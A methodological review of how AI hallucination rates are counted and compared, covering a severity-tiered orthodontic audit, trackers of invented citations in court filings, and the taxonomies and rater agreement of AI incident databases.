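I² is calculated only from the published rates and their sampling variances, not from the reasons the rates differ, so a 27-point gap between definitions affects it in the same way as a 27-point gap between models. Sorting the studies into subgroups can separate these causes only if each definition appears with a range of models and tasks. If every team that counted any inaccuracy tested an old model, and every team that counted only non-existent publications tested a new one, reviewers could not use statistical adjustment to determine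 how much of the gap was due to progress.

### Severity in the orthodontic audit

Even a consistent definition may count the wrong thing. Yang and colleagues found little or no link between whether a response contained a hallucination and whether its diagnosis was wrong. Allaf and Ozcan (2026), in *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, tested this directly by re-sorting failures according to what a dentist acting on them would do.

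One study tested five models on 100 questions about orthodontics. Forty-five of the questions deliberately included something that does not exist, such as a made-up brace system or measurement, so any detailed answer that accepted it had to be wrong. The study sorted failures into three tiers by their likely consequences. The top tier was for invented treatment protocols, outdated clinical claims and incorrect numbers, which could change a treatment decision. The middle tier was for invented devices, which would waste time or money. The lowest tier was for untraceable citations and misattributed discoveries, which would only hinder checking.

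Of the 500 responses, 449 (89.8%) were counted as containing at least one hallucination, and 65 (13.0%) contained one from the top tier. The 449 include 78 responses counted only because a request to a citation database failed, so nobody knew whether the reference existed. If those 78 are not counted as hallucinations, the rate is 74.2% of the 500 responses.

| Model | Any hallucination | The same, without the unchecked citations | Could change treatment |
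|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 73% | 50% | 10% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85% | 64% | 11% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 95% | 79% | 15% |
| GPT-4o | 96% | 78% | 13% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 100% | 16% |

Allaf and Ozcan state in their abstract that overall prevalence and clinically consequential error rank the models differently. The only difference is that DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o change places, and they are one point apart on overall prevalence and two points apart on clinically consequential error. The same pair changes places when the unchecked citations are left out, but there Allaf and Ozcan describe the order as almost unchanged.

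The gap between the best and worst models shrank from 27 points to 6, while their order changed far less. After correction for ten comparisons, no two models differed reliably in the top tier. They may still differ in safety, because a test of this size had only a 56% chance of detecting a six-point gap.

Most of the original 27 points came from citations. Llama gave 10.8 citations per response, and the study's search found no record of 48.9% of them. Claude gave 3.0 per response, of which 15.8% could not be found. Counting by response magnifies this difference. If errors were independent and every citation were as reliable as Claude's, a response with three citations would have a 40% chance of containing at least one untraceable reference, and a response with 10.8 would have an 84% chance. A model could therefore rank lower for citing more, even if its citations were just as reliable.

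The 13% figure needs as much caution as the 90% figure, because it depends heavily on how many trick questions the test contains. Serious errors appeared in 26.7% of responses to questions with a planted falsehood and 1.8% of responses to the others. The scoring rules exaggerate this difference, because they could record an invented protocol only on a trick question. No clinician outside the team rated the responses, and the team itself assigned the categories to tiers. When the team tried six versions of the top tier, its rate ranged from 11.4% to 43.6%. The audit's most robust result is that this rate stayed well below 89.8% in every version.

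Other medical studies have found a much larger share of serious errors. In *HalluCXR* (2026), a benchmark of chest X-ray interpretation, a keyword program found hallucinations in 61.9% to 82.3% of responses, depending on the model, while an AI judge found severe ones in 36.4% to 80.2%. Asgari and colleagues classed 44% of hallucinated sentences in clinical notes as major, meaning that they could affect diagnosis or management. A Japanese hospital applied the same major-or-minor scale to AI-drafted discharge summaries in *Implementation of an AI-Assisted Workflow for Rehabilitation Discharge Summary Creation* and classed 10 of 19 hallucinations (53%) as major. Because these two teams also both counted individual errors, a reviewer can compare their percentages, although 19 errors are too few to show a difference. Five of the six fabrications in the Japanese summaries were major, whereas Allaf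 and Ozcan put untraceable citations in their lowest tier. A fabricated detail in a patient's record and a fabricated reference carry different risks, so the type of error is a poor guide to its severity.

### What a review can still recover

Reviewers who cannot pool every study can often pool some of them, most simply by grouping studies by definition and giving each group its own estimate. Many papers make this possible by reporting their categories separately. For example, the neurocritical study's 28.3% can go in a group of studies that count non-existent publications, and its 55.0% in a group that counts any inaccuracy. The scabies study's rule is broader than the first definition and narrower than the second, so its rate is a maximum for the first quantity and a minimum for the second. Rates will still vary within each group, but not because of differing definitions.

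Separate estimates for each type of error serve the same purpose. According to *Can large language models serve as consultants for forensic cause of death*, 31.9% of GPT-4o's reports contained a factual error and 13.0% contained invented information. A reviewer could combine each figure with matching figures from other studies, but should not add them together, since one report may contain both. *Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine* proposes seven standard categories for medical hallucinations, which would make figures easier to match if researchers adopted them. However, most of the categories describe a kind of error, while one, harmful or unsafe recommendations, describes a consequence, so an invented drug dose could fit two categories.

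Reviewers can also pool comparisons made within studies. When a team tests two systems under the same rules, much of the effect of those rules cancels out. In the prescription study, adding reference information about the drugs reduced the hallucinated warnings from 42 to 10. The hallucination rate fell by 76% per prescription and 74% per warning, even though the two rates differ by a factor of two. Less of the effect cancels out when errors are common. If a model's error rate per statement fell from 3% to 1.5%, the share of faulty responses would fall by 47% for ten-statement responses but only 39% for 30-statement responses.

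If the original outputs are available, a reviewer can apply a single definition to all of them, as researchers have done with the raw records of clinical trials. Allaf and Ozcan published all 500 responses along with their coding. A reviewer who considers an invented brace system clinically dangerous can therefore move that category into the top tier, which raises the rate of serious errors from 13.0% to 24.8%. But few reviewers will have the outputs of every study they include.

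Future studies could save reviewers much of this work by publishing more than one rate. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026), a study of invented software packages, reports both the share of package names that do not exist and the share of responses that contain at least one such name. It also reports refusals, which lower the second rate but are not counted in the first. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, found factual error rates of about 26% to 36% and called for trials to adopt a common set of core outcomes that prioritizes safety and error measures.

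Some studies cannot be pooled because they did not count errors. *Generative large language models in the clinical management of Alzheimer's disease* covers 11 studies, only two of which counted hallucinations or errors. One counted invented scores on a memory test and found 3 from GPT-4 and 27 from LLaMA-2. The other found no fabricated responses to 60 questions from carers. To count errors in the remaining nine, a reviewer would first need the original answers.

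## Counting invented citations in court filings

Invented court decisions, like invented journal articles, should be among the easiest AI failures to count. Lawyers and people representing themselves ask a chatbot for precedents and file what it writes, and the judge or the other side discovers that some of the cases don't exist. Several people keep lists of these events, with totals ranging from 25 to more than 2,300. The totals differ mainly because the lists cover different places and periods, but also because their compilers disagree about whether anyone has to show that AI was responsible.

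### Charlotin's inclusion rule

The best-known list belongs to Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris. He started it in 2025 after noticing how little data there was on the problem, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). On the database's page, *AI Hallucination Cases*, Charlotin sets two main conditions for including a case. The court or tribunal must discuss the use of AI more than in passing, and it must have found or implied that a party relied on hallucinated material. An opponent's allegation is not enough, though he includes some decisions in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed, which he describes as "a judgment call on my part". He does not try to list every fake citation or every use of AI in court.

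Some entries meet these conditions only loosely. One from Manchester in 2023 is based on a report in the Law Society Gazette, and Charlotin notes that there may have been no formal decision. In *Mendez v. City of Topeka*, the court did not determine whether the brief contained hallucinations, so Charlotin relied on his own checking program, which found at least two.

He sorts the failures into four categories. "Fabricated" covers material that does not exist, and "false quotes" covers invented quotations. "Misrepresented" is a kind of faithfulness error in which the source does not support what the filing claims. "Outdated advice" includes citing a case that a later court has overturned.

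The database's page showed a total of 1,455 cases on 17 May 2026. The legal software company Vaquill saw a total of 2,184 there on 12 October, including 1,492 American cases, and Robert reported 2,334 on 23 November.

### Mata v. Avianca as one, 10 or 18

The case that made the problem famous is *Mata v. Avianca*, a personal injury claim against an airline. In June 2023 a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 for filing a brief with decisions that ChatGPT had invented. When challenged, the lawyers had submitted copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also written. Charlotin's entry supports at least four counts:

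| What is counted | Number |
|---|---|
| Cases | 1 |
| Non-existent decisions, in the written description | at least 6 |
| Fabricated case law, in the category column | 10 |
| All failures: 10 fabricated, 1 false quotation, 7 misrepresented | 18 |

The description does not explain the difference between six and ten. The extra four may come from the copies, which contained further false citations.

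*Mata* is an extreme example. The 50 most recent entries in a January 2026 version of the database, covering decisions from 9 to 23 January, average about three failures each. Adding up their category columns by who filed the document gives these totals:

| | People representing themselves | Lawyers, including one prosecutor | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | 28 | 22 | 50 |
| Fabrications | 60 | 32 | 92 |
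| Other failures | 27 | 35 | 62 |

People representing themselves account for 56% of the cases and 65% of the fabrications, but lawyers account for most of the false quotations, misrepresentations and outdated citations. Lawyers are ahead on these other failures only because a single brief contains 11 of them. Without it, their total would fall to 24.

A count of cases may include the same dispute more than once. Two of the 50 entries have "(2)" after the name, which suggests that the dispute already had an entry. The recorded numbers also don't give a total of failures for the whole database, because some early entries describe the failures only in words.

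### When nobody has shown that AI was the cause

A false citation does not prove that a chatbot wrote it. In *Gharavi v. Google*, one of the 50 January cases, the court attributed a citation to a non-existent Wisconsin case to a lawyer's reliance on Bloomberg Law, a legal research service. Charlotin lists Bloomberg Law as the AI tool, although his summary does not mention generative AI.

In 44 of the 50 entries, the column for the AI tool contains only the word "Implied". Another three are marked "Unidentified", and three name a product. Many of the 44 probably did involve a chatbot, since a person working by hand has little reason to invent a precedent that the other side can look up. But if the list included only cases with a named tool, it would shrink from 50 to three, so the standard of proof could change the total far more than most disputes over what "hallucination" means.

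*State v. Smith*, which the Nebraska Supreme Court decided on 4 December 2026, tests such a standard. According to Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #22* (2026), the court found two fictitious citations in the brief for a criminal appeal. The lawyer admitted that the cases did not exist and that she had not checked them properly, but said that "no generative artificial intelligence was used to write" that part of the brief. She could not explain where the citations came from, and the court made no finding about their origin. It removed them and the arguments that relied on them, and referred her to its disciplinary counsel.

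The research firm Axis Intelligence nevertheless included the case among 48 incidents in its LLM Production Incident Tracker. Axis accurately reported the lawyer's denial but named generative AI as the system involved. The entry broke Axis's published rule, which excludes judgments that identify false citations without establishing where they came from. As part of its screening, Axis requires an exact quotation from the source document, but Newsroom America points out that a quotation can be accurate without supporting the assigned category. The lawyer's denial does not prove that AI played no part, so the most accurate label is "origin unknown". Removing the case would reduce the total by only about 2%, but the same mistake could affect other entries.

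The same court had dealt with a similar dispute in March 2026. In *Prososki v. Regan*, a divorce appeal whose opinion FindLaw publishes, the other side asserted that AI had produced the false citations. The court struck the brief and dismissed the appeal. According to the case's entry in another tracker, from Legal AI Governance, the court listed 22 problematic authorities in a chart. The entry's field for the AI tool includes both the assertion and the lawyer's denial, so a researcher who wants only confirmed cases can see that this one needs checking.

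Courts often have little reason to determine whether AI invented a false citation. The Nebraska court reiterated in *Smith* that lawyers must verify their citations whether or not they use AI, so a judge can punish a false citation without finding out where it came from. Counting only the cases in which a court found that AI invented the citation will therefore miss real AI failures, but including suspected cases will probably add some human mistakes.

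Sometimes the evidence of AI use comes from outside the judgment. In November 2026 the Guardian reported that a senior Crown prosecutor had cited an imaginary precedent in the High Court. *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (guestposter, 2026) quotes a passage from the report, in which two judges called her explanation "unsatisfactory" and the newspaper said it understood that the reference came from an AI answer to an internet search. A tracker that accepts press reports could list this as a confirmed AI failure, while one that relies on judgments might have to treat the cause as unproven.

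### Three counts for the United Kingdom

Matthew Lee, an English barrister, keeps a separate tracker for the UK. It had 76 entries on 3 September 2026 (Lee, 2026, *76 UK Cases of AI Hallucinated/False Citations*) and 100 by 28 October (Lee, 2026, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*). A month later, the Bureau of Investigative Journalism searched published judgments and found at least 25 affected cases in England and Wales (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *Bureau Trawl Shared With Guardian Finds at Least 25 England and Wales*). The two counts cover different things, so the gap between them doesn't show that Lee's definition is four times as broad.

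| | Lee | Bureau | Charlotin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area | United Kingdom | England and Wales | Worldwide, with UK cases among them |
| Period | All years to 28 October 2026 | 2026, to late November | All years |
| Must AI be the confirmed cause? | No: suspected and disputed cases count | Unclear | No, but the court must usually find or imply it |
| Other material included | Related false-citation incidents | AI-written witness statements | Other AI-generated arguments |
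| Unit | Research entry | Court case | Decision, with exceptions |

Lee's breakdown by court shows that at least four of the 100 entries come from Scottish courts and tribunals, and some of the 24 from employment tribunals may also be Scottish. Removing the four leaves 96, so counting the whole UK rather than only England and Wales explains little of the gap.

Whether the Bureau included tribunals matters much more, and this is unclear from Bot Mutiny's account. Tribunals are specialist bodies that hear disputes over matters such as employment, tax and immigration, and they supply most of Lee's entries. His total for the High Court, County Court, Family Court and Court of Appeal is only 26. If the Bureau meant "court cases" literally, the comparable figures are 26 and at least 25. That close match could be partly a coincidence, since Lee's 26 may include decisions from before 2026.

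If the Bureau did include them, the counts may still differ because they cover different periods. Lee added 24 entries in the eight weeks to 28 October, almost as many as the Bureau found for most of a year. Some may concern older decisions he had only just found, but if most date from 2026, different periods cannot explain the whole gap. The search method or the definition would have to explain the rest.

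Each definition covers cases that the other does not. The Bureau's examples include a police officer who told Microsoft's Copilot to write a victim's statement and make it as tear-jerking as possible. The complaint concerned how the officer prepared the evidence, and Bot Mutiny mentions no invented citation. Lee includes an incident for which he had not located a judgment, so a search of published judgments would miss it. He also warns that his total counts "research entries, not necessarily unique judgments". Finding out how much each of these differences matters would require comparing the two lists case by case, rather than subtracting 25 from 100.

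Charlotin's UK entries should be easier to compare with Lee's, because both lists include tribunals and cover several years. The 50 January entries include only one from Britain, a tax tribunal case called *Huish* with four fabricated decisions, so they can't be used to estimate a national total. The comparison would require filtering Charlotin's table by country and using the version from the same date as Lee's.

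### What the growth figures show

Charlotin's running total has risen more than elevenfold since July 2025, when MPR News (2025) reported 206 cases.

| Date | Cases in Charlotin's database |
|---|---|
| July 2025 | 206 |
| Late January 2026 | 912 |
| 17 May 2026 | 1,455 |
| 10 October 2026 | 2,184 |
| 23 November 2026 | 2,334 |

The database includes cases from as far back as 2023, although MPR News described the 206 cases as dating only from that spring. Charlotin had only recently begun compiling the database, so some of its early growth came from adding older cases.

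A series like this is useful only if its inclusion rule stays the same, and the rule seems not to have changed. The wording is identical in the January and May 2026 versions. eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucination Cases* (June 2025) already described the database as covering suspected AI use. A month later, MPR News wrote that it covered cases in which a court had issued a warning or other punishment. This was probably a loose description rather than an earlier rule, since nine of the 50 January entries record no outcome.

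Robert reports that Charlotin finds cases through referrals, targeted searches and automated extraction. This part of the method is less stable. Nine of the 50 entries credit the same outside contributor, so the count could fall noticeably if that person stopped sending cases.

Robert gives 462 cases for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the fourth up to 23 November. Charlotin attributes the decline largely to better models and tools. He may be right, but the counts for recent quarters are also the least complete.

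The published figures give an idea of how incomplete they might be. The four quarters add up to 1,390 cases, so 944 of the database's 2,334 cases are from before 2026. The January version had 912 cases, at least 50 of them from 2026, so it contained at most 862 earlier ones. If the quarterly figures refer to the dates of decisions, at least 82 older decisions entered the database after late January. The third quarter would need 86 late additions to match the first quarter's present figure, so delays in adding cases could explain much of the apparent fall. The fourth quarter's low count is even less reliable.

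Lee's total rose by almost a third in eight weeks of the same autumn. This is consistent with a decline in Charlotin's quarterly figures, because Lee's total rises when he adds an entry, regardless of when the court ruled. Comparing the trends would require sorting both lists by decision date. Even then, a change in the tools would show up late, because weeks or months can pass between a filing and the decision that criticises it.

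### Why the trackers cannot give a failure rate

An invented citation enters Charlotin's database only if the person filing it doesn't catch it, the judge or the other side notices it, the court discusses it, and Charlotin or a contributor finds the decision. A change at any of these stages can alter the count even if the tools fail just as often. For example, better checking by lawyers would lower it, and more suspicious judges would raise it. Misrepresentations are probably easier to miss than fabrications, because the cited case exists and somebody has to read it to find the error.

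The trackers also can't be used to calculate a rate, because nobody knows how many filings people prepare with AI. If there were 100,000 in the third quarter of 2026, Charlotin's 376 cases would be about 0.4% of them, but only about 0.04% if there were a million. In 2025 Charlotin told the American radio network NPR that he suspected there were "many, many, many more" cases than he had recorded. In 2026 he told Robert that there were not that many "all things considered". His database cannot show how common the problem is because it contains only the cases that came to light.

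The same gap prevents a comparison between lawyers and people representing themselves. People representing themselves account for 64% of Lee's entries and, according to *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026), most of Charlotin's cases. They might make more mistakes with AI, use it more often, or file more documents in the tribunals where Lee finds many of his cases. Lee says his percentages do not establish different rates of error.

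A failure rate requires a known set of outputs. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* cites a 2025 article by Varun Magesh and colleagues, which found that legal research tools hallucinated at rates of 17% to 33%, even though they retrieve documents before answering. These rates come from testing the tools and are a poor guide to how many false citations reach a judge, because a careful user can remove them first.

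An audit of finished documents can measure how many invented citations reach readers. Yin (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checked 111 million references in 2.5 million scientific papers and conservatively estimated that 146,932 of those from 2025 were hallucinated. That is about 0.13% of all 111 million, but the estimated rate for 2025 alone is higher because the total includes references from other years. A comparable audit of court filings would have to check every citation in a random sample of filings, including those no judge had questioned. It would measure the share of citations that do not exist, but the auditors would still have to decide which ones to attribute to AI.

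## One incident database, several taxonomies

The court trackers follow one kind of failure in one setting. The AI Incident Database (AIID) accepts reports of harm from any AI system, from car crashes to false accusations, and outside groups classify its incidents using their own taxonomies. The number of hallucinations a researcher counts in it therefore depends on whose labels they use.

### Reports, incidents, issues and variants

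AIID's main unit is the incident, an event in which an AI system allegedly harmed people, property or the environment, or nearly did. Editors link each incident to reports, which are news articles and other public documents that describe it. In *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024) counted more than 750 incidents and more than 3,000 reports.

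McGregor, Paeth and Lam (2022) introduced two further types of record in *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants*. An issue is a harm that has not yet happened or that nobody has detected. One example is the discovery, before anyone had exploited it, that small changes to a street sign can fool image-recognition software. A variant has the same causes and AI system as a known incident and involves similar harm. Editors list variants under the original incident instead of giving each one a new number.

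Variants matter for chatbots because, as Paeth and colleagues point out, even a small probability of hallucination can affect thousands of people when a product has millions of users. If a chatbot told a thousand people the same false story, AIID could list one incident with 999 variants. Its incident total is therefore closer to a count of known problems than a count of failures.

### What the three taxonomies cover

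The first of AIID's three taxonomies comes from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University and classifies harm. It separates tangible harm, which requires an observable injury, loss or damage, from intangible harm, such as a violation of rights. Two annotators classify each incident independently before a review.

The Goals, Methods and Failures (GMF) taxonomy covers the causes of incidents, recording what the system was for, what technology it used and what went wrong technically. Pittaras and McGregor acknowledge in *A Taxonomic System for Failure Cause Analysis of Open Source AI Incidents* that outsiders seldom know the exact cause. Annotators therefore mark each label as "known" or "potential".

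The third scheme comes from the MIT AI Risk Repository, a collection of published AI risks. Its causal taxonomy records whether a human or an AI caused the problem, whether it was intentional, and whether it arose before or after deployment. Its domain taxonomy sorts risks into seven domains, such as misinformation, and their subdomains. A language model assigns the MIT labels, while people assign the CSET and GMF labels.

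| Taxonomy | Incidents classified | Share of the database at the time |
|---|---|---|
| CSET, first edition | About 100 (2021) | All |
| CSET, second edition | 214 (2024) | At most 29% |
| GMF | 188 (2024) | At most 25% |
| MIT, on AIID's website | 988 (2026) | At most 62% |
| MIT, on its own tracker | 1,600 (2026) | Possibly all |

The first two 2026 shares assume a database of at least 1,600 incidents. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* gives that number for the Initiative's AI Incident Tracker, a website that displays the automated labels. The figure of 988 comes from the AI Incident Database's *MIT* page, where the category counts in each causal field add up to that number. CSET gives a higher figure for its second edition, nearly 300 incidents, and says it stopped annotating in June 2024.

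In *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (July 2026) wrote that nobody had applied any of these taxonomies to the full database. That matches AIID's website today, but earlier efforts did cover the full database. *The First Taxonomy of AI Incidents* (McGregor, 2021) reported that CSET had classified every incident then in the database, and *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) described running the MIT taxonomies on the full dataset with a language model. The difficulty is keeping the classifications up to date as new incidents arrive.

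Some gaps in the labels are deliberate. GMF describes technical failures, so it mostly does not apply to a deepfake that worked as its maker intended. A missing GMF label can therefore mean either that the taxonomy does not apply or that nobody has labeled the incident yet.

### Where one false accusation lands

In March 2023, a lawyer in California asked ChatGPT for a list of legal scholars who had sexually harassed someone. It named Jonathan Turley, a law professor, and described an incident on a class trip to Alaska, citing a Washington Post article. According to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT falsely accuses law prof of sexual harassment; is libel suit possible?*, Turley had never taken students on such a trip, no student had accused him, and the article did not exist. The false accusation is classed as a factuality error and the nonexistent article as a fabrication.

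The AI Incident Database's *Incident 506* page lists GMF and MIT, but not CSET, as the taxonomies applied to this case. In the table below, the MIT rows give the published labels, while the CSET and GMF rows give the labels that each taxonomy's definitions suggest.

| Taxonomy | What it records | The Turley incident |
|---|---|---|
| CSET | The harm and who suffered it | Probably intangible harm, to Turley's reputation |
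| GMF | The system's goal, technology and technical failure | A language model answering a question; the exact cause is uncertain |
| MIT domain | The type of risk | Misinformation, subdomain 3.1 (false or misleading information) |
| MIT causal | Who or what caused it, with what intent, and when | AI, unintentional, after deployment |

CSET's label would change to "tangible" if Turley could show he had lost money. GMF is harder to apply. The most common known failures on the AI Incident Database's GMF page include generalization failure (68 incidents), unsafe exposure or access (47) and lack of transparency (42). Generalization failure, in which a system performs badly on cases unlike its training data, might fit, but an outsider could only infer this.

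Someone searching the incident's title and summary for "hallucination", "fabrication" or "misinformation" would miss it, because the editors describe a false accusation and a false story. Filtering by the MIT domain "Misinformation" would find it. Searching the full text of the reports might also work, but the result would depend on the words each journalist chose. The Washington Post's headline, for example, uses "makes up facts".

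The three attached reports do not all describe the same failure. Judging by their headlines, one is mainly about invented guilty pleas, and another explains why certain names make ChatGPT stop responding. AIID lists the problem with names separately, as incident 855.

The MIT filter finds the Turley incident, but it would give a poor count of hallucinations. Subdomain 3.1 contains 105 incidents, including any in which a system spread false information without inventing it. Some inventions are probably classified elsewhere, because the tracker assigns each incident only one subdomain. An invented court case could count as false information (3.1), overreliance by the lawyer (5.1), or a lack of capability or robustness (7.3). Adding all 253 incidents in 7.3 would raise the total from 105 to 358, or from 11% to 36% of the 988, but many of those added would have nothing to do with text.

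The domain also covers less than the everyday meaning of its name. MIT reserves subdomain 3.1 for false information that a system produces or spreads inadvertently, and puts deliberate disinformation campaigns under malicious use. A researcher who wants every AI-generated political falsehood would need to search both domains.

### How far raters agree

A filter is only as reliable as the labels it uses. Paeth and colleagues reviewed AIID's incidents and two of its taxonomies, and report that labelling is difficult when events have no clear start or end, failures repeat, harm is spread across society, or facts can't be recovered. They also report that better definitions and examples reduced disagreement between annotators using CSET's taxonomy but did not eliminate it, partly because annotators have different cultural and personal experiences. The study includes no agreement figures, so it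 does not show how often annotators disagree.

The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) reports agreement between two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research, who read the reports for ten incidents and classified them independently. Their weighted kappa, a version of Cohen's kappa that penalises large disagreements more than small ones, was 0.31 for the severity of each type of harm and 0.56 for the risk levels in the EU's AI Act. By the usual convention, 0.31 is only "fair" agreement.

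The reviewers then settled their differences, and the team compared the labels from eight language models with the agreed labels. Several models matched or exceeded the human level of agreement on severity, domain and cause. After the team clarified the prompt for the AI Act levels, Claude Opus 4.6 matched or exceeded the human level on all five taxonomies tested. The tracker's website now describes its agreement with expert consensus as comparable to that between two experts.

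That comparison favours the models. Suppose the reviewers had independently chosen the same subdomain for seven of ten incidents and settled the other three by adopting one reviewer's choice. On average, each reviewer would have matched the agreed labels on 8.5 incidents, but a model would need to match only seven to reach the "human baseline".

The sample of ten incidents is also very small, so a model that matched eight of them could have a true match rate anywhere from 44% to 97%. The team revised the prompt using the same ten incidents on which it reported the improvement, but it plans a larger study with separate test incidents. The sample contained one incident from each domain and an extra one from each of the three most common, so only one came from Misinformation, the domain most relevant to counting hallucinations. The pilot therefore cannot show whether the tracker reliably separates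 false information from categories such as overreliance.

Repeated runs measure a model's consistency, not its accuracy. Claude Opus 4.6 gave the same answer 94% of the time when the team ran it three times on the same incident, compared with 69% for Claude Haiku 4.5, the least consistent model.

#### A larger collection with weaker agreement

OWASP, a software security organisation, publishes a list of the ten most important security risks in applications built on language models. In *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)*, two of the list's leaders, Lambros and Wilson (2026), checked it against real incidents. Three language models sorted 6,639 incidents into 20 categories. The incidents came from software vulnerability databases and AIAAIC, a public list of AI controversies, rather than AIID.

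As a further check, Lambros and Wilson classified 46 incidents from a second OWASP team's collection. They reproduced 26% of the label assignments, or about 12 if each incident had one label. With so small a sample, sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 16% to 40%. The result suggests that labels may not carry over from one collection to another, but it does not show whether the models, the original curators or the unfamiliar kind of incident caused the mismatch.

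In their main human check, which was much larger, one reviewer labelled 1,200 incidents from the text alone, then saw the models' votes and made a final decision. The reviewer's first label differed from the models' consensus 75% of the time, but the final label differed from the consensus on only 553 incidents, or 46%. The reviewer may have corrected mistakes after seeing the votes, or may have deferred to them. With only one reviewer, nobody can tell how far a second person would have agreed. The sample also had a different mix of categories from the full collection, so 46% is not an error rate for all 6,639 labels.

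Misinformation was one of the categories with unclear boundaries. A deepfake video that spreads a political lie could fall under misinformation, the use of AI as a weapon, or attacks that use images or sound. Lambros and Wilson ranked misinformation second by incidents, but they warn that some of those incidents could equally well belong to the neighbouring categories. The experts who voted on the list ranked it 13th. A deliberate deepfake that counts as misinformation here would usually fall under malicious use in the MIT taxonomy, so the two taxonomies' totals for "misinformation" are not comparable.

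#### Perfect agreement on the consequence

*Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) reports the highest agreement. It sorts 50 incidents into six classes, and 14 of the 50 are composites that Bajaj built from anonymised company failures. An engineer received the class definitions and descriptions of 20 incidents, without Bajaj's labels, and gave each one the same class as Bajaj had (Cohen's kappa = 1.00).

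Two of the 20 incidents involved invented legal advice or citations. Both raters recognised the mechanism as hallucination but filed the incidents under "Safety & Compliance" because of the legal consequences. Bajaj associates hallucination with the class "Model Drift", defined as a shift in a model's output that the team using it did not cause. That definition excludes a chatbot that had always invented legal cases. The raters therefore had no suitable class for hallucination, and a count by class would not show it, even though they agreed perfectly.

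The study shows that two experts could apply these six definitions consistently, but not that the classes suit someone who wants to know why the system failed. The agreement score of 1.00 is also uncertain, because 20 matches out of 20 are compatible with a true disagreement rate of up to about 14%. Bajaj discloses that the engineer wrote a paper the study cites as related work.

### The case for several taxonomies

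AIID's founders expected disagreement of this kind. McGregor argued in 2021 that the database should not offer a single "canonical source of truth", because reasonable people would have good reasons to classify an incident differently. Sidhu and colleagues add that a database can use taxonomies of both cause and harm, because they describe different aspects of an incident. Legal definitions, they argue, do have to be reconciled, because they determine what companies must report.

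In the Turley incident, a lawyer assessing damages needs to know about the harm to Turley's reputation, while an engineer trying to prevent a repeat needs to know the technical cause, so a single label would serve one of them badly. Labelling both the failure and the harm can also reveal patterns. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) coded both for 499 reported incidents. Most of the incidents arose from the way people used the systems, but the harm fell on people other than the user.

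Such an analysis needs incidents with both labels, and AIID has too few of them. In 2024, at most 188 of its 750 or more incidents could have had both a CSET and a GMF label. If the two groups had chosen incidents independently, the expected overlap would have been about 54, or 7% of the database. The actual overlap may be higher if both groups started with the same well-known cases. The Turley incident has only one of the two labels.

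The MIT labels cover far more incidents, but they do not replace the other two schemes. The causal labels for Turley (AI, unintentional, after deployment) would also fit many car crashes. The domain taxonomy mixes causes with consequences. "Discrimination" is a harm, "malicious actors" is a type of culprit and "lack of capability" is a technical weakness. Mylius added a separate scale, based on CSET's, for ten types of harm because the domains leave out some, such as physical injury and financial loss. The tracker's team has also suggested scoring every domain for relevance instead of choosing one, so an invented court case could count as both misinformation and overreliance.

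McGregor's argument is also weaker when raters use the same taxonomy. An engineer and a lawyer may reasonably prefer different categories, but the two MIT reviewers applied the same severity scale to the same reports. Their kappa of 0.31 suggests that the instructions, the reports or both left too much to judgement, a problem that adding another taxonomy would not fix.

#### From 23 subdomains to 24

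Taxonomies also change. AIID's website still describes 23 MIT subdomains, while the tracker's June 2026 update uses 24. The 24th is very probably "multi-agent risks", which appears in a list in a presentation hosted by NIST but not in AIID's list.

The new subdomain has little effect on how Turley's incident is classified, because it involved only one chatbot. It could have more effect on subdomain 7.3, which may include incidents where several AI agents interacted badly. If 20 of its 253 incidents moved to the new subdomain, 7.3 would shrink by 8% even though no system had become more reliable. Someone comparing AIID's labels with the tracker's could mistake this drop for a trend.

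The AI Incident Database (AIID) addresses part of this problem in its *RAIC AIID Taxonomy Policy* (2025). It prefers new taxonomies whose owners have already applied them to all relevant incidents and will keep them up to date. It also asks for a unique identifier for each category and, ideally, a way to map it to other taxonomies. However, these are preferences for new taxonomies, and AIID leaves responsibility for each taxonomy with the group that contributed it. When CSET stopped annotating, its labels stayed in the database but went out of date.

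### Permanent numbers and changeable labels

Software security has a way to change classifications without losing track of the events. The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list gives each publicly known software flaw a permanent number, so that companies, researchers and governments can be sure they mean the same one. A separate list, Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), names the types of mistake that cause such flaws. Heartbleed, a 2014 flaw that let attackers read data from web servers' memory, is CVE-2014-0160. Its type, reading beyond the end of a block of memory, is CWE-125. If analysts decided another type fitted better, they could change the CWE label and keep the CVE number.

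Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) adopt this separation in *The Agent Incident Registry*, a list of 487 records about AI agents. They define agents as systems that act through tools or with some independence. Each record has a number that the curators never reassign. The curators started with 602 candidates from 17 kinds of source and merged 115 duplicates using written rules. Under these rules, several reports of one event become one record, as does a campaign with many victims. A software flaw and a later attack that exploits it get separate records only if the attack has its own source and raises a separate question of actual harm.

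The labels can change while these numbers stay the same. Kumar and colleagues later added categories from an OWASP list of agent risks and recorded how they had assigned each one. When two records turned out not to involve AI, the curators kept them and labelled them as not involving AI. The label is "unknown" where a source does not establish a fact.

The registry also marks 113 records in which it is debatable whether the AI agent acted. Among the records in which the agent acted, 33% involved actual harm, but that share could range from 27% to 42% depending on how one resolves the disputed cases. As with the court trackers, these shares are not failure rates.

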